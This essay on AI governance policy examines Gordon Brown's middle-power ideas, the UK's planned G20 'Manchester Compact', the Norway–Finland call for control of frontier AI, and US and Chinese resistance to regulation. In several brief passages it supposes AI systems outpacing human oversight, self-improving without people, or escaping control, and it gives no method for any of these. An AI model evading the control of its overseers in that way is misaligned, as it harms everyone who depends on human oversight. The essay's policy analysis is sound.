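Brown conceded that a "new concert of countries" was "unlikely" ever to overrule the United States and China on nuclear disarmament or "AI and cyber regulation". The two countries can threaten others with force, tariffs, trade bans and sanctions, and the United States can also cut them off from the dollar.

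These reasons might make other governments afraid to try, but Brown left out a more basic obstacle, which is that the coalition has no authority over the American and Chinese companies that build most frontier AI. It could set conditions for selling AI in its own markets, which might influence the companies if those markets were large enough. But it could not inspect a laboratory in California or stop a training run in Hangzhou without the consent of the government there. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) likewise argued that British plans to use the G20 for AI safety need the support of both the United States and China.

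A few lines later Brown listed the climate crisis, humanitarian aid, peacemaking and the war against poverty as areas where he saw "no reason" why the other countries could not make progress. He did not list AI, which is consistent with his concession, but the Guardian's summary of the column named AI among the subjects on which like-minded countries must "deliver". The like-minded countries were not acting together on AI either. Brown cited Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as an advocate of their leadership, but four weeks later the UK had not signed a Finland-led declaration on human control of AI (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

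Brown proposed that countries discuss how to get beyond two arrangements for AI. In the United States, he wrote, technology "dominates the state", while in China the government has the upper hand. He did not explain the contrast. He presumably meant that private American companies decide what to build and release, while the government depends on them and hesitates to restrain them. In China, the ruling party can direct companies and use their products for censorship and surveillance. Brown seems to want a third arrangement, in which an elected government controls the companies and the law controls the government.

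The contrast is too neat as a description of the two countries. The United States forbids its companies to sell the most advanced chips to China, which is a case of the state dominating technology, and Brown listed trade bans among its powers. The contrast is more useful as a warning that a treaty between the two that only strengthened governments against companies would deal with the American problem but could make the Chinese one worse.

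### *The Future Starts With Us*

Brown's book, *The Future Starts With Us* (Brown, 2026), came out on 3 September 2026, eight days after the column. The publisher's description mentions polling of nearly 100,000 people in 45 countries, and war, migration, economic disruption and climate collapse, but not AI. The book's main idea is that the breakdown of the international order and the decline of local community life are connected. Brown gave the statistical basis for this in the column, where he wrote that people who are active in their communities, with ties across ethnic and religious lines, are 50 percent more likely to support international cooperation. This is a correlation, and it may arise because open-minded people are more likely to do both.

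The book discusses AI in terms of what ordinary people can do about it. "The public can direct and manage how this latest disruption plays out", Brown writes, and people need not be at the mercy of "unaccountable Silicon Valley ideologues". In *Gordon Brown’s got a big idea*, a review for The New World, Taylor (2026) found this curiously optimistic and asked how it would sound to someone whom AI recruitment software had rejected for hundreds of jobs. Brown also suggests setting up local Facebook groups for people with shared hobbies, but Taylor pointed out that Facebook's owner, Meta, decides how many people see a group's posts.

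Taylor's examples show that people have little power over AI as job applicants or users. They have more as voters, and Brown could reply that an elected government can regulate recruitment software even if an applicant cannot. But people would have to vote for such a government, and Taylor notes that Brown's own research found that the public wants cooperation but often prefers to vote for isolationists. The reply also relies on governments, because a residents' association can press its MP to support AI rules but cannot negotiate them with the Chinese government. Yet the publisher presents as Brown's "most urgent insight" that citizens, rather than summits, will decide the future.

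## The UK's attempt at a G20 agreement on AI

The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to use it to negotiate an agreement on AI. His plan would test two of Brown's ideas. Brown considers the G20 the right forum for repairing international cooperation, and by August 2026 he thought that middle powers, influential countries other than the United States, China and Russia, could start efforts that the largest powers would not. In his new book, Brown hopes that Britain can lead what Taylor called "a new era of middle-power internationalism".

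Brown addressed his August column to Burnham, but there is no evidence that Brown influenced the AI plan, and searches found no comment from him on it. The day after Burnham announced the plan, Time published Brown's column *America Must Win Back Its Global Standing* (Brown, 2026), which argues that the United States still has what it takes to lead the world. In August he had written that it would not lead. These views are consistent if he means that a different American government would behave differently, but the UK will have to negotiate with the present one.

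### What Burnham proposed

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the UK could be an "honest broker" and draw up global principles and standards for AI. The Norwegian news report *Burnham* (Teknisk Ukeblad) says he based the offer on the UK's connections: it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, works with China, India and Brazil, and sits on the UN Security Council. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he also said governments should take the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to technology companies.

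The government had not yet decided what the rules should contain. Six days after the speech, a Foreign Office minister answered a House of Lords question about talks on an international approach to superintelligent AI. The minister described the work of British regulators and the exchange of information between testing institutes, but did not mention the G20 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

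Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
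- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. He quoted a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned Burnham about this, was broadly sympathetic. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) noted that his committee had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier.

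The second and third principles could become enforceable rules. Governments would have to decide which incidents companies must report and how quickly, how much access the independent experts get, and what happens to a developer that fails a check. Burnham has not answered these questions, but AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The fourth principle is so broad that almost any government could claim to follow it already.

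The first principle is the most important and the hardest to keep. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI's letter also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If so, G20 leaders would be promising a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. They could more realistically agree on what a developer must do when it cannot show that a system is under control.

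Burnham conceded that the world cannot wait until the November 2027 summit. He offered other countries AISI's expertise in the meantime and asked companies to cooperate with it on independent evaluations. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to call the head of OpenAI. These arrangements are voluntary, like the testing agreement at Bletchley three years earlier.

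### International agreement before British law

When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government has no timetable for such a bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties that depend on a system's risk. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. It is also passing a law on cyber security, but Burnham acknowledged that this does not fully deal with AI.

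If the G20 agreed on rules before the UK passed its own law, a company that works in many countries would face one set of requirements, and the UK would not risk driving developers away by regulating alone. But the UK would be asking other governments to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could impose duties on at least one leading developer without other countries' agreement. If ministers wait for the summit, a British AI act is unlikely before 2028.

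### The Norwegian and Finnish call

The day before Burnham's UN speech, Norway and Finland published a more specific proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first two signatories were Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, whom Brown had cited in August. The proposal contains three requests.

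The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach agreed levels of capability.

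The last request goes well beyond Burnham's four principles. An institution with those powers would combine the standard-setting of the Financial Stability Board with some of the inspection work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the leaders promised only to "explore" it. They also addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, though only a government can make a test mandatory.

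Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China had not joined.

Of the eight countries that Brown hoped would lead, Canada and Australia were among the first signatories, but Italy, Japan, the UK, France, Brazil and South Korea were not. The president of the European Commission signed, but this does not commit the governments of France and Italy, which are EU members. Kenya, where Brown's pollsters had found strong support for cooperation, also signed. So did Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, none of which Brown had named. As he predicted, middle powers started something without the largest powers, though most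 of them were not the ones he had in mind.

Critics attacked Burnham for not signing. He replied at the UN that his G20 plan could include proposals from others, such as Norway's. He may also have thought that a neutral mediator should not sign a text that the United States and China had not joined. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but it makes the two efforts less likely to compete.

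The membership of the two groups is also relevant to Brown's preference for the G20. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) signed the call at its launch. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it gives Burnham a fixed date for leaders to decide. But it leaves out the Netherlands, which signed the call and is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. It also leaves out Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two other signatories with ambitions in AI.

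### The case that rules will fail without the United States and China

One reason to agree with Krasodomski that the British plan needs both powers is that the G20 works by consensus, so either country can weaken a text or keep it from becoming a full G20 agreement. When the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. They could adopt the Manchester Compact the same way, but it would not bind American companies.

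The absence of these two countries is more serious for AI than it would be for climate policy. If half the world cuts its emissions, the climate still benefits, but a single AI system that escapes human control could do harm everywhere, including in countries that followed every rule. An agreement among careful countries would help by reducing the number of developers taking risks, but it would not cover the developers closest to building such a system. It would also burden those countries with rules that their competitors did not have to follow.

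President Donald Trump's statements are the best evidence for this argument. On 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Independent checks with real consequences would probably count as robust regulation. The four principles without such consequences might not, so Burnham may find it easier to get the US to sign if he weakens the compact.

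China is less hostile to international rules, but it wants a large part in writing them. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. Chan and Alden, foreign policy researchers at the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt the international supply of AI. In GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that the two powers appeared to be heading for confrontation.

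Middle powers also tend to follow the United States. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, expects Europe to have to follow the American lead on regulation, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). Support for his view comes from Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. Brookings counted 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and the EU joined in June 2026 after France initially opposed it. Japan and South Korea are on Brown's list of potential leaders, but neither was among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish framework. Brookings considers joining an American framework the default when middle powers have not built their own. That is an argument for building one, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026)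 found that middle powers increasingly see the need.

### The reply: shared danger and market access

Supporters of an agreement answer that the United States and China would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that an unchecked race between them would end in catastrophe for all humanity. This is a prediction, but some evidence suggests that the two governments can act on a common fear. Both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In early November 2026 even Trump said he did not mind "guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

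Trump's condition shows why a shared interest may not be enough. Each government may want both countries to be careful, but be more afraid of being the only careful one. If so, neither will slow down unless it can see that the other has. Burnham's third principle, independent checking, would therefore matter most to a deal between them, but its tools are the least ready, at least for checks on computing power. The UK has a small base for this work because it chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The United States belongs to the network, but China was not a founding member.

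A crisis might make governments more willing to agree. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examined how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommended that governments prepare for it. The G20's own history fits this pattern, since its leaders began meeting only after the financial collapse of 2008. But relying on a crisis is risky, because the first serious loss of control over AI might not leave time for a summit.

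The other reply is that countries can spread their standards through trade without the consent of the US or China. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The best evidence in AI comes from the EU. Its AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the voluntary code that helps companies comply. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

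The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement to protect the ozone layer and one of Brown's favourite precedents, worked partly in this way. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. But the United States, a leading producer of those chemicals, helped negotiate the protocol and backed it from the start. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade restrictions can bring in reluctant countries once a major producer has agreed, but weaker evidence that they can bring in the major producer.

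Companies and governments can also resist. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation, and in 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The UK has a much smaller market than the EU, so it would need partners to make a threat to exclude companies credible. The 26 countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish call, together with the rest of the EU, would be a market few companies could afford to lose.

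Even a market of that size gives governments power mainly over products that companies want to sell there. Governments could require tests and incident reports before a model goes on sale. But recursive self-improvement, the danger Burnham put first, could happen inside a laboratory with models a company has never offered to anyone, so a ban on sales would come too late to prevent it.
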